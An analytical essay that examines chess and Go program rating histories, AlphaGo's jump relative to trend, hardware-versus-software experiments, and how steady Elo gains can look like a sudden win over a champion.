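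The record shows no sign that the pace of improvement changed when programs reached the human champion's level. By July 2020 the top program on the Swedish list had reached 3,558, a gain of 47 points a year since 2006. Even AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, was close to the trend line. Some readers had objected to its absence from the Princeton post's graph. DeepMind's graph puts it just below 3,500 in 2017, and a gain of 50 points a year from 2006 gives 3,452. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but AlphaZero was clearly not decades ahead.

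In August 2026 the best chess engines were still rated below 4,000 Elo, and Frederic Friedel, a chess journalist and co-founder of ChessBase, predicted that none would ever exceed that rating. *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) argues that chess is a draw with best play, so a strong enough program can always draw, even against a perfect opponent. The 4,000 figure is Friedel's own guess. One of his readers had extrapolated the share of draws in computer games and put the limit at 3,700 to 3,800.

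Ratings should bunch together near the limit, wherever it is. If a perfect player wins one game in ten against a very strong engine and draws the rest, its expected score is 0.55, a lead of only 35 rating points. A large improvement in play might then add very little to a program's rating. Smooth ratings in the last few years are therefore weaker evidence against jumps than smooth ratings in the decades before 2006, when programs had plenty of room to improve.

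Go programs also took decades to advance from beginner to top human level. They were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest, so by Grace's dates the advance took more than 30 years. She puts a beginner at 30 kyu, which is 38 grades below 9 dan. That timespan is consistent with her finding in a 2013 survey, where she estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades.

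### Turning handicap games into ranks

Go had no equivalent of the Swedish rating list for chess programs. Go programs seldom entered human tournaments, so most had no rank until they began playing on the KGS server. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that the data on playing strength from before then are poor.

Nick Wedd, who runs computer-go.info, estimates the strength of leading Go programs from their public games against people of known rank. He subtracts the handicap from the person's rank. If the program wins, it was probably not much weaker than the adjusted rank, and if it loses, it was probably not much stronger. Because the weaker side sometimes wins, he allows a margin of one stone in each direction. Each game gives only a lower or an upper bound, so an estimate needs both wins and losses.

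At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese insei (young players training to become professionals) each played a game against Handtalk, the world's leading Go program, and gave it 11 handicap stones. Wedd treats insei as amateur 6 dan, and 11 grades below that is 6 kyu. Handtalk won two of the games, which makes a strength below 7 kyu unlikely, and lost one, which makes a strength above 5 kyu unlikely. Wedd's best guess is therefore that Handtalk was about 6 kyu.

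The method assumes that a stone represents the same difference in strength at every level. It counts each professional grade as a third of a stone, which makes a 1 dan professional equal to an amateur 6⅓ dan and a 9 dan professional equal to an amateur 9 dan. Wedd also cautions that the players' ranks come from national associations and servers whose scales differ considerably, and that the program in a given game may have been a grade or so weaker than the best of its day.

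His rule of leaving out games with handicaps of 18 stones or more probably makes the early programs look too strong. It excludes the 25- to 30-stone games that suggested a level of 20 to 25 kyu, far below Handtalk's 6 kyu. The difference may come from the opponents. A person who knows a program's weaknesses can exploit them repeatedly, while an insei playing it for the first time has to discover them during the game. A single rank can't describe a program whose results depend so much on its opponent.

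### Go programs improve in bursts

The Ing Foundation's million-dollar challenge provides another early record, because programs won prizes at smaller and smaller handicaps. Grace found that the programs improved by a little under a stone a year, but unevenly. In one year the record went from 17 stones to 13, and in another three years it didn't move. Some of this unevenness is due to the rules, since progress could only be recorded in steps of two stones.

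Faster processors let chess programs look further ahead, but between about 2000 and 2006 they did little for Go programs, which had no good way to use the extra speed. That changed in 2006 with UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. UCT plays most of its sample games from moves that have done well so far, while still trying some it has hardly explored. With more computing power it can play more sample games, and many processors can share the work.

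| Date | Evidence | Approximate strength | Stones gained per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | Handtalk's games with 11 stones | 6 kyu | – |
| 2009 | Zen's rank on KGS | 1 dan | 0.5 |
| 2012 | Zen's rank on KGS | 5 dan | 1.3 |
| Early 2015 | Best ranks on KGS | 6 dan | 0.3 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol | 9 to 10 dan | 3 to 4 |

The table mixes different kinds of evidence, but they agree where they overlap. In March 2012, Zen beat a 9 dan professional with a four-stone handicap. On Wedd's scale, that suggests a strength of about 5 dan, or 5½ if the handicap is worth only 3½ stones, as he assumes. This fits Zen's rank on KGS.

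From 2009 to 2015, Go programs were already stronger than most club players. People often leave out those years and describe a leap from a program that needed an 11-stone handicap against a young trainee to one that beat Lee Sedol. Even with those years included, progress in Go looks quite different from progress in chess. Go programs improved quickly once they had Monte Carlo tree search and slowly after 2012, and then AlphaGo gained more in one year than other programs had in the previous three.

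### The size of AlphaGo's jump

Measuring the jump takes four numbers: AlphaGo's strength, the strength of the program it is compared with, the time between them and the normal rate of progress. Lee was a 9 dan professional, so a program equal to him would be at 9 dan on Wedd's scale. AlphaGo scored 0.8 points per game against him, which corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points, or about one dan at DeepMind's figure of 230 points per dan. That would put AlphaGo at 10 dan. But five games are weak evidence, since a program exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of them almost one time in five. A range of 9 to 10 dan is reasonable.

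One possible baseline is the best program of early 2015, which played at about 6 dan. AlphaGo was three to four stones stronger about a year later. At one stone a year, that gain would take three to four years, so subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of two to three years.

The other baseline is the set of programs that had adopted neural networks by January 2016. The strongest was the experimental version of Zen that briefly ranked around 7 dan. AlphaGo's lead over it was smaller, at two or three stones, but only about two months had passed. At one stone a year, the jump is again two to three years of progress.

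| Baseline | AlphaGo's lead | Jump at 1 stone a year | Jump at 0.65 stones a year | Jump at ⅓ of a stone a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best program of early 2015 (6 dan) | 3 to 4 stones | 2 to 3 years | 4 to 5 years | 8 to 11 years |
| Neural-network Zen, January 2016 (7 dan) | 2 to 3 stones | 2 to 3 years | 3 to 4 years | 6 to 9 years |

The first of the three right-hand columns uses Grace's long-run average rate. The second uses the rate between Handtalk's 6 kyu in 1997 and the 6 dan of early 2015, and the third uses the rate from the slow years between 2012 and 2015. The choice of rate matters much more than the choice of baseline. We get a jump of ten years only if we assume that the slow years were the real trend, and that assumption depends on a gain of a single grade.

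The estimate of the long-run rate could also be too low. If the programs of 1997 were 20 to 25 kyu, as the games with very large handicaps suggest, they gained about one and a half stones a year or more after that. The jump from the early 2015 baseline would then equal between one and two years of progress at that rate.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 is harder to rate, because its results against people and against programs give different ratings. It won all five of its formal games against Fan and three of five faster, informal ones. Fan was a 2 dan professional, or about 6⅔ dan on Wedd's scale, and a score of eight out of ten puts AlphaGo about one stone above him, between 7½ and 8 dan. That is less than two stones better than the best program of early 2015, and at one stone a year, the jump amounts to only about one year of progress.

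AlphaGo looked much stronger in its four-stone handicap games against the program Crazy Stone. If the handicap was worth 3½ stones and AlphaGo's 77% winning rate almost one more, it was about 4½ stones ahead, although these games used a single-machine version that was weaker than the one Fan played. That is a jump of almost four years if the earlier trend was one stone a year, and more than twelve if it was a third of a stone a year. Estimates for the same program in the same month therefore range from one year to more than twelve, depending on the opponent and the trend used.

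Games between programs may exaggerate the difference, as they may in chess. Crazy Stone may also have played below the level its makers achieved with it in public events. The results against people are more relevant to when a computer would beat the champion, but there are only ten of them.

### Was AlphaGo a decade ahead?

The AlphaGo paper says that people had thought a win like AlphaGo's over Fan Hui was at least a decade away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cited the paper when he wrote, after the news of Fan Hui's defeat, that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. But if the experts had been too pessimistic, a program could arrive ten years before they expected it and still be only slightly ahead of the trend.

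Miles Brundage gave a smaller estimate in his Future of Life Institute article. Going by the programs' reported performance, he thought AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule". He argued that its victory was less sudden than it looked, though he quoted the president of the British Go Association, who called it a "large, sudden jump in strength".

Brundage also doubted that the usual comparison of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone was fair, because DeepMind had a much larger team and much more computing power. He read DeepMind's results as showing that AlphaGo on its smallest hardware was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. DeepMind had also trained AlphaGo on a large collection of games from KGS, and he suspected that this accounted for some of its strength.

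Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came to a similar figure in a 2021 written debate with Yudkowsky about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually. He thought AlphaGo's jump was "more like a few years" and that it happened because the best Go program had been the work of an individual programmer until a large laboratory took over. He expected Go strength to look regular if plotted against research spending as well as time. He admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail and shouldn't get much credit for explaining it afterwards.

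Yudkowsky answered that AlphaGo contained little new AI technology and that anyone could list its technical forerunners, but that those forerunners "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". He also pointed out that no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was trying to build such a system. In his view, major advances often happen where too few people are investing for anyone else to be close behind.

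The order of events supports him. Zen's neural-network version reached 7 dan three months after AlphaGo beat Fan, and Facebook's program made most of its progress in the few months before January 2016. So in the autumn of 2015, the public programs that used AlphaGo's main technique were probably weaker than the best ones that didn't. A forecaster who looked only at playing strength would have had no reason to expect much from them.

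The January programs are a better guide to what would have happened without DeepMind. They were two or three stones weaker than the March version of AlphaGo, and at the normal rate of improvement another team would have caught up in two or three years. Facebook's program had recently gained that much in a few months, so the wait might have been shorter. Brundage and Christiano seem to be right about this, and the claim that AlphaGo was a decade ahead is very hard to defend.

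Greater effort explains the jump in Go strength, but the jump still matters for predicting dates. Strength might well rise smoothly when plotted against spending, but someone who wanted to know when programs would reach a given level needed a plot against time.

DeepMind's later versions make its lead look larger. The AlphaGo Zero paper rates that program, announced in October 2017, at 5,185 and the version that beat Lee at 3,739. At 230 points per dan, the 1,446-point difference is more than six stones. DeepMind's programs would have gone from the 6 dan baseline of early 2015 to 15 or 16 dan in under three years, about seven years ahead of a trend of one stone a year. But the conversion from Elo to stones comes from amateur ranks and may not hold so far above human play. Yudkowsky wondered whether Elo still measured the same thing at that level, and Christiano called it "extremely problematic"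 there.

These jumps are small compared with those in other technologies. AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the trends. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of sending a message about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. Chess had no jump of ten years, and Go wasn't among the case studies. At a trend of one stone a year, AlphaGo would have made a ten-year jump only if DeepMind had raised the level of the best program by 11 stones in a single year, from 6 dan to 17. AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has seen no convincing argument that AI is more prone to large jumps than other technologies, though it regards the question as open.

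## Experiments on computing power and program design

Computers and programs improved together, so a rating record can't show how much of AlphaGo's jump came from DeepMind's hardware and how much from its methods. An experiment can separate the two by running an old program on a new computer, a new program on an old computer, or one program with different amounts of computing power. The results also help show which jumps a forecaster could have predicted.

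### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke, a member of the forum LessWrong, asked when a home computer could have matched Kasparov if it had run a modern program. Hippke used Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, and limited how many positions it could examine, which has much the same effect as a slower processor. Hippke estimated a rating for each limit from about 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies and older programs, then used published speed tests of old machines to link each limit to a year.

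Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at 2019 speeds. Its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, at roughly the speed of a 486 processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to reach that level, and examined 200 million positions a second. Stockfish 8 examines about 6,200 a second on a 1995 Pentium, roughly 30,000 times fewer.

Home computers were therefore fast enough to match the champion about a decade before anyone had written the software. Hippke's tests put Stockfish 8 at about 3,000 on a Pentium II, a common home computer in 1997, when the best home programs were at about 2,450. The difference of 550 points equals eleven years of progress at 50 points a year. If a programmer had discovered all of Stockfish 8's methods at once in 1997, chess would have had a discontinuity of more than ten years without any change in hardware. Progress was gradual because programmers found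 the improvements a few at a time.

These figures are approximate. Hippke simulated the old machines and may have given the program more memory than those machines had. He thought the dates could be off by two years. The newer program's advantage also shrinks on the slowest machines, since no program can do much with very little computing power.

### Old chess programs on new computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment to distinguish software that is better on any machine from software that is better only because it suits larger machines. He proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, both run on old hardware, and the tester reduces the new program's computing power until they are level. In the second, both run on new hardware, and the tester increases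 the old program's computing power until it catches up. If the new program is simply more efficient, the ratio of the old program's computing power to the new program's should be about the same in both matches.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. In the reverse test, the newer version matched the older one with about 1/27 of the computing power, although that figure comes from only ten games. The two ratios are close, so there was little sign that Stockfish had become better adapted to larger machines over those eight years.

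A good home processor ran Stockfish about eight times as fast in 2021 as in 2013. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between Stockfish 3 and the 2021 version was 379 points on the CCRL rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own test games, so Hippke attributed 30 to 50% of the progress to hardware.

This probably overstates hardware's contribution. Both gaps come from games on equivalent hardware, so they measure software alone, and the 189 points from faster computers should be added to them. With the CCRL figure, total progress was 568 points, and hardware supplied a third of it. The computing ratios give hardware a similar share, three-eighths, because better software was worth a factor of 32 (five doublings of computing power) and better hardware a factor of eight (three doublings).

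Hippke then tested Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s. It lost all of its first 1,000 games against Stockfish, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. In a longer run on a rented server, it drew 18 games out of 1,911 and won none. That put it 941 points behind Stockfish 13, with a margin of error of 63.

| Program and computer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Rebel 6 on a 1994 Pentium | 2,415 |
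| Rebel 6 on a modern computer | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 13 on a modern computer | 3,630 |

The modern computer let Rebel examine about 200 times as many positions per move, which added 274 points. The whole gap is 1,215 points, so hardware accounts for 23% of it and software for 77%. Hippke's guess beforehand was close, at 70% for software.

The lowest rating in the table comes from the Swedish list and the others from the CCRL list, and the two scales may not match. If they were 100 points apart, hardware's share would be 16% or 28%, depending on which scale runs higher. Hippke also played only fast games, without the libraries of opening moves and solved endings that programs normally use, though these seem to matter little.

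### How much software progress is adaptation?

The Rebel results suggest a different answer to Christiano's question than the results for the Stockfish versions. Rebel gained about 36 points each time its computing power doubled. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel running on a modern computer while using about 800 times less computing power. From that level, it gained the 941 points in just under ten doublings, or almost 100 points per doubling.

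If Rebel kept gaining 36 points per doubling, it would need another 26 doublings, or about 70 million times as much computing power, to catch Stockfish 13 running on a modern computer. Even if the rating scales differed by 100 points in Rebel's favour, the factor would be over 500,000. The newer software is thus about 800 times as efficient as Rebel at Rebel's level of play, and at least hundreds of thousands of times as efficient at its own level. Much of the progress in software over 25 years was in making better use of large machines.

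In practice Rebel would probably need even more than that, because returns diminish as programs get faster. In a test of the 2013 program Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points. Doubling it from about 2 million to 4 million added only 79.

Some of the progress credited to software also depended on hardware. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions, a technique that *PAWN* (2026) traces to Japanese chess programs in 2018. Training such a network takes computing power, but the tests measure only the computing power used to play a game. Stockfish 13 therefore doesn't meet Christiano's request that testers leave out knowledge that programs gained from computing power unavailable in the old program's day. He had asked for this because such knowledge makes human research look more productive than it was.

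### Estimates of the split

In 2013, Grace had estimated how much progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms, without running new matches. Across six areas of computing, she found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, so hardware accounted for between a half and two-thirds of the total. For chess and Go she estimated hardware's share at about half, though she called the chess figures very noisy. One of her checks compared programs on equivalent hardware. The best program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006, and faster machines could not have contributed to that gain.

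*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a program with ten times the computing power was 242 rating points stronger on average. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. Among 104 Go programs since 1990, the gain was almost the same, at 246 points, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation.

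| Estimate for chess | Method | Share credited to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2013 | Rating lists and earlier hardware tests | About half |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 | Comparison of 31 programs | 88% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, 2013–2021 | Matches with varied computing power | About a third |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, about 25 years apart | Matches with varied computing power | 23% |

The 88% is hard to interpret, because the programs with the most computing power were usually also the newest and had the best software. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers' experiments have shown that computing power causes better performance. It certainly does, but the effect is perhaps smaller than they estimate. By their estimate, Rebel should have gained about 550 points from its faster computer, twice what Hippke measured, but Stockfish 13 gained more than they would predict. Their line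 runs through a series of programs, each written for the machines of its own time, so it includes gains from adapting programs to larger machines as well as gains from the machines themselves.

Recent work on language models also casts doubt on any fixed split between computing power and program design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains in training efficiency to two changes that help more as models use more computing power. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. According to the research group Epoch AI, this switch cut the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of 6.3 in small training runs of 10^15 operations, and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger.

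Extending that trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but Epoch AI warns that the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short. It also suspects that better training data explains much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Neither work covers chess or Go. But if software improvements depend on scale, as they seem to have done between Rebel and Stockfish, Grace's figure of 50 to 100% is an average over the machines of her time and may not hold for larger ones.

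### AlphaGo on machines of different sizes

The best test of hardware in Go is in the first AlphaGo paper. Silver and colleagues gave the program two seconds a move and varied the number of graphics processors, which ran its neural networks. AlphaGo's rating was about 2,200 with one graphics processor and 48 CPUs, and well above 3,000 with 280 graphics processors and 1,920 CPUs spread across many machines.

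In his Future of Life Institute article, Miles Brundage concluded that hardware alone had raised one design from amateur to professional strength. He took this as a sign that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range. He suggested that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, the same methods might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in one leap. They probably could not have produced a superhuman program if the project had started ten or twenty years earlier.

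Most of the gain seems to have come from the first few graphics processors. In a separate tournament with five seconds a move, the version with 176 processors won 77% of its games against the version with eight, a lead of about 210 points, or under 50 per doubling. Going from one processor to 280 added more than 800 points, so going from one to eight probably added at least 500.

The 2,200 figure is less informative than it looks because the standard single-machine version had eight graphics processors, and removing seven may have left the search waiting for the networks' output. A version designed for one graphics processor might have played better.

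The same problem affects Brundage's point that the smallest AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Crazy Stone used slightly fewer ordinary processors and no graphics processors, so the hardware was roughly similar. But AlphaGo had two seconds a move in that test, while Crazy Stone's rating was based on five, so AlphaGo's lead would have been larger with equal time.

Nobody tried the reverse by running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster the size of DeepMind's. Older tests suggest they would have gained less than the extra hardware might imply. Grace reproduced results for the Go program Pachi, which gained fewer points with each doubling of computing power and did worse still when the work was spread over separate machines. Brundage thought the closest match to AlphaGo was Facebook's program, which used up to 64 graphics processors but only eight ordinary processors. It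 went offline after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, so a direct test was no longer possible.

### Strong Go with almost no search

AlphaGo's networks could also play without searching. Its strongest move-choosing network, which picked each move from the current position alone, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan on the KGS server that played out 100,000 random games before each move. The best earlier network, also playing without search, had won only 11% against Pachi. By the Elo formula, the improvement is about 660 points, or nearly three dan.

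DeepMind first trained the network on human games. This stage alone took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. DeepMind then got this gain by training the network further on games against itself. Much of the computing happened before the match, so a scaling study that varies only the hardware used during play leaves it out.

Later networks needed even less hardware to play well. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that KataGo, an open-source Go program, reached 5 dan on the Online Go Server with a single processor core and only one step of search per move. The commenter said the older programs can't reach that rank even on large clusters. Server ranks differ, so this 5 dan may not equal Zen's 5 dan on KGS, but the result is still strong evidence that Go programs didn't improve just because they played on larger machines.

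Chess networks can also play well without search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites one from DeepMind that reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess. Lichess ratings aren't equivalent to FIDE ratings, but 2,895 is far above the level of an ordinary club player.

DeepMind's later programs also became stronger while using less hardware to play. Thompson and colleagues count 48 of Google's specialised AI chips in the system that beat Lee Sedol. The version that beat Ke Jie a year later ran on four, and DeepMind rated it about 1,100 points higher. Brundage's inference holds for a fixed design, but better training soon added more strength than moving from the smallest to the largest hardware setup in the scaling study.

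### Which inputs give warning of a jump

A large budget gives some warning of a sudden jump, and a forecaster can estimate how much strength it might add. In 2013 Grace reported that Go programs gained around 100 points per doubling of computing power, and less at the high end. Having 100 times the usual hardware amounts to between six and seven doublings, which would add at most 660 points, or almost three dan. That would raise the 6 dan programs of early 2015 to just under 9 dan, close to Lee's level. Even as an upper limit, this estimate would have been a good reason to doubt that programs needed another ten years to beat the champion.

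Computing power predicts the strength of a particular program much less well. The Go programs studied by Thompson and colleagues typically differed by about 400 points, or almost two dan, from the strength that the fitted line predicted from their computing power. For chess programs, the typical difference was 180 points.

Team size is harder to convert into rating points, but forecasters could have seen that little effort was going into Go programs. Grace's 2013 survey lists Zen, Crazy Stone and several others as the work of one or two people, and most of the rest as university projects. DeepMind's team of 15 to 20 was secret for a time, but forecasters could still have known that an ordinary-sized company could hire ten times as many people as the leading programs had. Small teams would have been a weaker warning sign in chess, where IBM had been funding a specialised machine for years.

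The most useful sign of a coming jump in ability is probably a new method that keeps improving with more computing power, because it makes a large budget worth spending. Researchers can check for this cheaply by running a program at several speeds. Once Monte Carlo tree search let Go programs benefit from extra speed, a large company could make them stronger by paying for more computing power. With neural networks, it could also make them stronger by spending money on training.

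However, fast early improvement may not last. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that learned by playing itself on limited hardware and levelled off about 400 points below the top of its Stockfish 13 scale. A forecaster who extended its early gains would have overestimated it. More training seemed likely to add only tens of points, and closing the gap would probably require changes such as a larger network or more search during training.

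None of these signs would reveal a coming jump from better software on ordinary machines, such as Rybka's in 2008, which had no large company or supercomputer behind it. Nor would they reveal a well-funded project that stays secret. DeepMind published the size of AlphaGo's cluster on 28 January 2016, less than six weeks before the first game against Lee.

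## How steady progress can look like a sudden victory

Expected scores change fastest when two players are nearly level, so a program can seem to overtake the champion suddenly even if its strength has risen at a steady rate. For a given rate, the Elo formula shows how many years the program should take to go from usually losing to usually winning. A victory is evidence of a jump only if that change took less time than the formula predicts.

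### From hopeless to dominant

Rearranging the formula gives the rating lead, D, that goes with an expected score, E:

D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

A player who scores 90% against an opponent is rated about 382 Elo points higher (400 × log₁₀ 9), and one who scores 10% is rated about 382 points lower. To go from scoring 10% to scoring 90% against the same opponent, a program has to gain about 763 rating points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year.

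A program's score changes slowly with its rating when it is much weaker or much stronger than its opponent. A gain of 50 rating points adds less than two percentage points to the score of a program that is 500 points behind, but seven to the score of a program that is level with its opponent.

The result doesn't depend much on the shape of the curve. According to Regan, the United States Chess Federation originally used the normal distribution, set so that a 200-point lead gave a score of 75%. On that curve, the same change takes 760 points. The two curves differ more for very unequal players. A program 800 points behind scores about 1% on the current curve and about a third of that on the old one.

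The change could take longer than the formula implies, though. The formula predicts that players with a 200-point lead will score 76%, but Regan notes that they score slightly under 75% in practice because ratings are uncertain. If the true figure were 73% and the rest of the curve stretched to match, the change would take about 880 points, or nearly 18 years.

### Longer matches make the change faster

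Champions usually play matches of several games, which reduce the role of luck. Suppose there are no draws, the games are independent and the program wins each one with probability p. It wins a five-game match if it wins three, four or five games, so its chance is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 and the 5 count the orders in which three or four wins can occur. Stopping the match once one side has three wins would not change the winner. The chance of winning the match reaches 90% when p is 0.753, where the three terms are about 0.26, 0.40 and 0.24. That takes a lead of 194 points. A program 194 points behind has a 10% chance, so going from a 10% chance to a 90% chance takes a gain of 388 points, or just under eight years.

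For a match with any odd number of games, n, the calculation adds up the chances of every winning total:

P = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k games the program wins. In a 25-game match, a program with a 62.5% chance of winning each game has a 90% chance of winning the match. That corresponds to a rating lead of 89 points, so going from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning the match takes 177 points, or about three and a half years.

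| Years before or after drawing level | Rating difference | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning a five-game match | Chance of winning a 25-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 before | −400 | 9% | 0.7% | Below 0.01% |
| 4 before | −200 | 24% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 2 before | −100 | 36% | 25% | 7% |
| Level | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 after | +100 | 64% | 75% | 93% |
| 4 after | +200 | 76% | 91% | 99.8% |
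| 8 after | +400 | 91% | 99.3% | Above 99.99% |

For longer matches, the number of rating points a program must gain to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning is roughly 890 divided by the square root of the number of games. A steadily improving program therefore needs half as much time to gain them when the match is four times as long. For a 100-game match, it would need less than two years.

Infrequent matches make the change look even faster. If a champion played a five-game match against the best program only once every eight years, the program could lose clearly in one match and win clearly in the next.

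### Draws and good days

Draws reduce the role of chance in a match. Suppose half of all games end in draws and the program's expected score is 0.6. In a hundred games, it will on average win 35 and lose 15, so it wins 70% of the games that have a winner. If the share of draws stays at half, going from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning the match takes about 255 rating points in a five-game match and about 125 in a 25-game match.

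Because games can be drawn, a match can also end in a tie. Two equal players would tie about a quarter of their five-game matches, leaving each with a 38% chance of winning. A program that has caught up with the champion may therefore need a few more months of progress before it has an even chance of winning outright. Go matches with a komi of 7½ have no draws, so the simpler calculation applies to them.

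Assuming that games are independent makes the change look faster than it is. A champion might be ill for a whole match, or find a weakness in the program and use it in every game. Suppose such things typically shift the real gap between the players by 100 points from one match to the next. Without draws, the change in a 25-game match then takes about 310 points instead of 177, and playing more games in the same match barely reduces that number.

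### Who is overtaken when

Programs overtake every other player before they overtake the champion. In a simple model, human ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300 points. Grace (2015) reached a similar figure in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* by dividing a range of 2,000 points by seven. Under this model, a program that gains 50 points a year overtakes a million players as follows:

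| Level the program has reached | Points above the median player | Years since passing the median player | Players in a million at or above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median player | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Top 10% | 384 | 8 | 100,000 |
| Top 1% | 698 | 14 | 10,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 927 | 19 | 1,000 |
| Top 0.01% | 1,116 | 22 | 100 |
| Best of a million | 1,426 | 29 | 1 |

The program takes about 14 years to get from the level of the median player to the top 1%, and almost 15 more to reach the best player. People at different levels therefore give very different dates for when the program became strong. By the time it can score 10% against the champion, the median player can expect to score about one point in 400 games against it. A player in the top 1% has been losing to it more often than not for seven years, while someone who only follows championship matches has not yet seen any of this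 progress.

In this model, the program's rating rises at a constant rate, but its rank improves unevenly. Around the median, where players are most concentrated, the program overtakes about 66,000 of the million players in a year. At the edge of the top 1% it overtakes fewer than 4,000 a year, and in the last year before it reaches the best player it overtakes one or two. A chart of the program's percentile would rise steeply and then look almost flat for 15 years, and a forecaster might mistake the flat stretch for a plateau in ability.

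A logarithmic chart of the number of players still ahead can make the program seem to accelerate towards the champion. Cutting that number from 10,000 to 1,000 takes about four and a half years, while cutting it from ten to one takes just under three.

Go's ranks can also make steady progress look uneven. If professional ranks are a third of a stone apart, a program that gains one stone a year rises one professional rank every four months. After decades at amateur level, it would pass through all nine professional ranks in under three years.

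### Separating an apparent jump from a real one

Steady progress is enough to explain the change in Deep Blue's results between 1996 and 1997. A gain of 50 rating points by a program near the champion's level adds about 0.4 points to its expected score over six games. Deep Blue's score rose by 1.5 points, but if half the games end in draws, chance alone typically changes the score by about 1.2 points from one six-game match to the next. A larger improvement would also fit the result.

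Steady progress should change results faster in Go than in chess. At DeepMind's figure of 230 Elo points per dan, a program that gains one stone a year gains 230 points a year. It would go from a 10% to a 90% score in single games in just over three years, and from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning a five-game match in about 20 months. The Elo value of a stone may therefore partly explain why the machines' victory seemed more sudden in Go than in chess.

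Steady progress doesn't explain AlphaGo's win. The best program of early 2015 played at about 6 dan, so a gain of one stone a year would have brought programs to about 7 dan by March 2016. A program at that level would have been two dan, or 460 points, below Lee Sedol, with about a one in 400 chance of beating him in a five-game match. Even an 8 dan program would have had only a 7% chance. The match format made the change more visible, but DeepMind's program had moved ahead of the trend.

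Results against several opponents of fixed strength are a better test for a sudden jump in ability. A real jump should improve results against all of them, including those the program was already beating. A match against the champion is a poor test because steady progress also produces a rapid change in those results.

Public attention is also a poor guide to when ability jumps. Steady progress can explain Deep Blue's famous 1997 win over Garry Kasparov. The largest jump AI Impacts found in its chess ratings came in 2008, two years after programs had, by its estimate, passed the best human.

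### Real ratings and the bell curve

Chess ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, but the standard deviation depends on which players are listed. *A Discrete Evolutionary Model for Chess Players' Ratings* (Fenner, Levene and Loizou, 2011) studied FIDE's lists from 2007 to 2010. The standard deviation rose from 166 to 210 points as the number of players grew from about 77,000 to 109,000, and the average fell from 2,100 to 2,016 because newcomers tended to be weaker.

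A program whose rating stayed at 2,300 would have risen from about the 89th to the 91st percentile of that list. A forecaster who measured progress by percentile would have had to allow for the weaker players who had joined it.

National lists include more ordinary players than FIDE's list, which for a long time included only players rated at least 2,200, and later 2,000. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* (Vaci and Bilalić, 2016) describes a German database of more than 130,000 players, including hobby players, with an average rating of 1,592, a median of 1,628 and a standard deviation of 369. A program gaining 50 points a year would pass the average player in the German database eight or nine years before it passed the average player on FIDE's 2010 list.

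Another study, *Structure constrained by metadata in networks of chess players*, found standard deviations of 276 rating points for games played in person and 228 for games played online. The model's figure of 300 is therefore plausible for a broad group of players, though no single figure fits every group.

The normal distribution fits worst at the top of the ratings, which is the part that matters most for the champion. For the German figures, it predicts that the best of 130,000 players would be rated about 3,200, some 300 points above the highest rating any human has achieved. So the number of real players must fall faster near the top than the curve implies. If the best player were rated 2,882, the human record, a program would need 25 years to reach that level from the German median, rather than the 32 years it would need to reach 3,200.

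Fenner and colleagues found that FIDE ratings have a slightly longer tail of weak players than of strong ones. Arpad Elo, who designed the rating system, had preferred a curve with a longer tail of strong players, which he said fitted his data slightly better. That curve would put the champion further from the top 1%. The figure of 15 years to get from the top 1% to the best of a million is therefore rough, and probably too long for chess.

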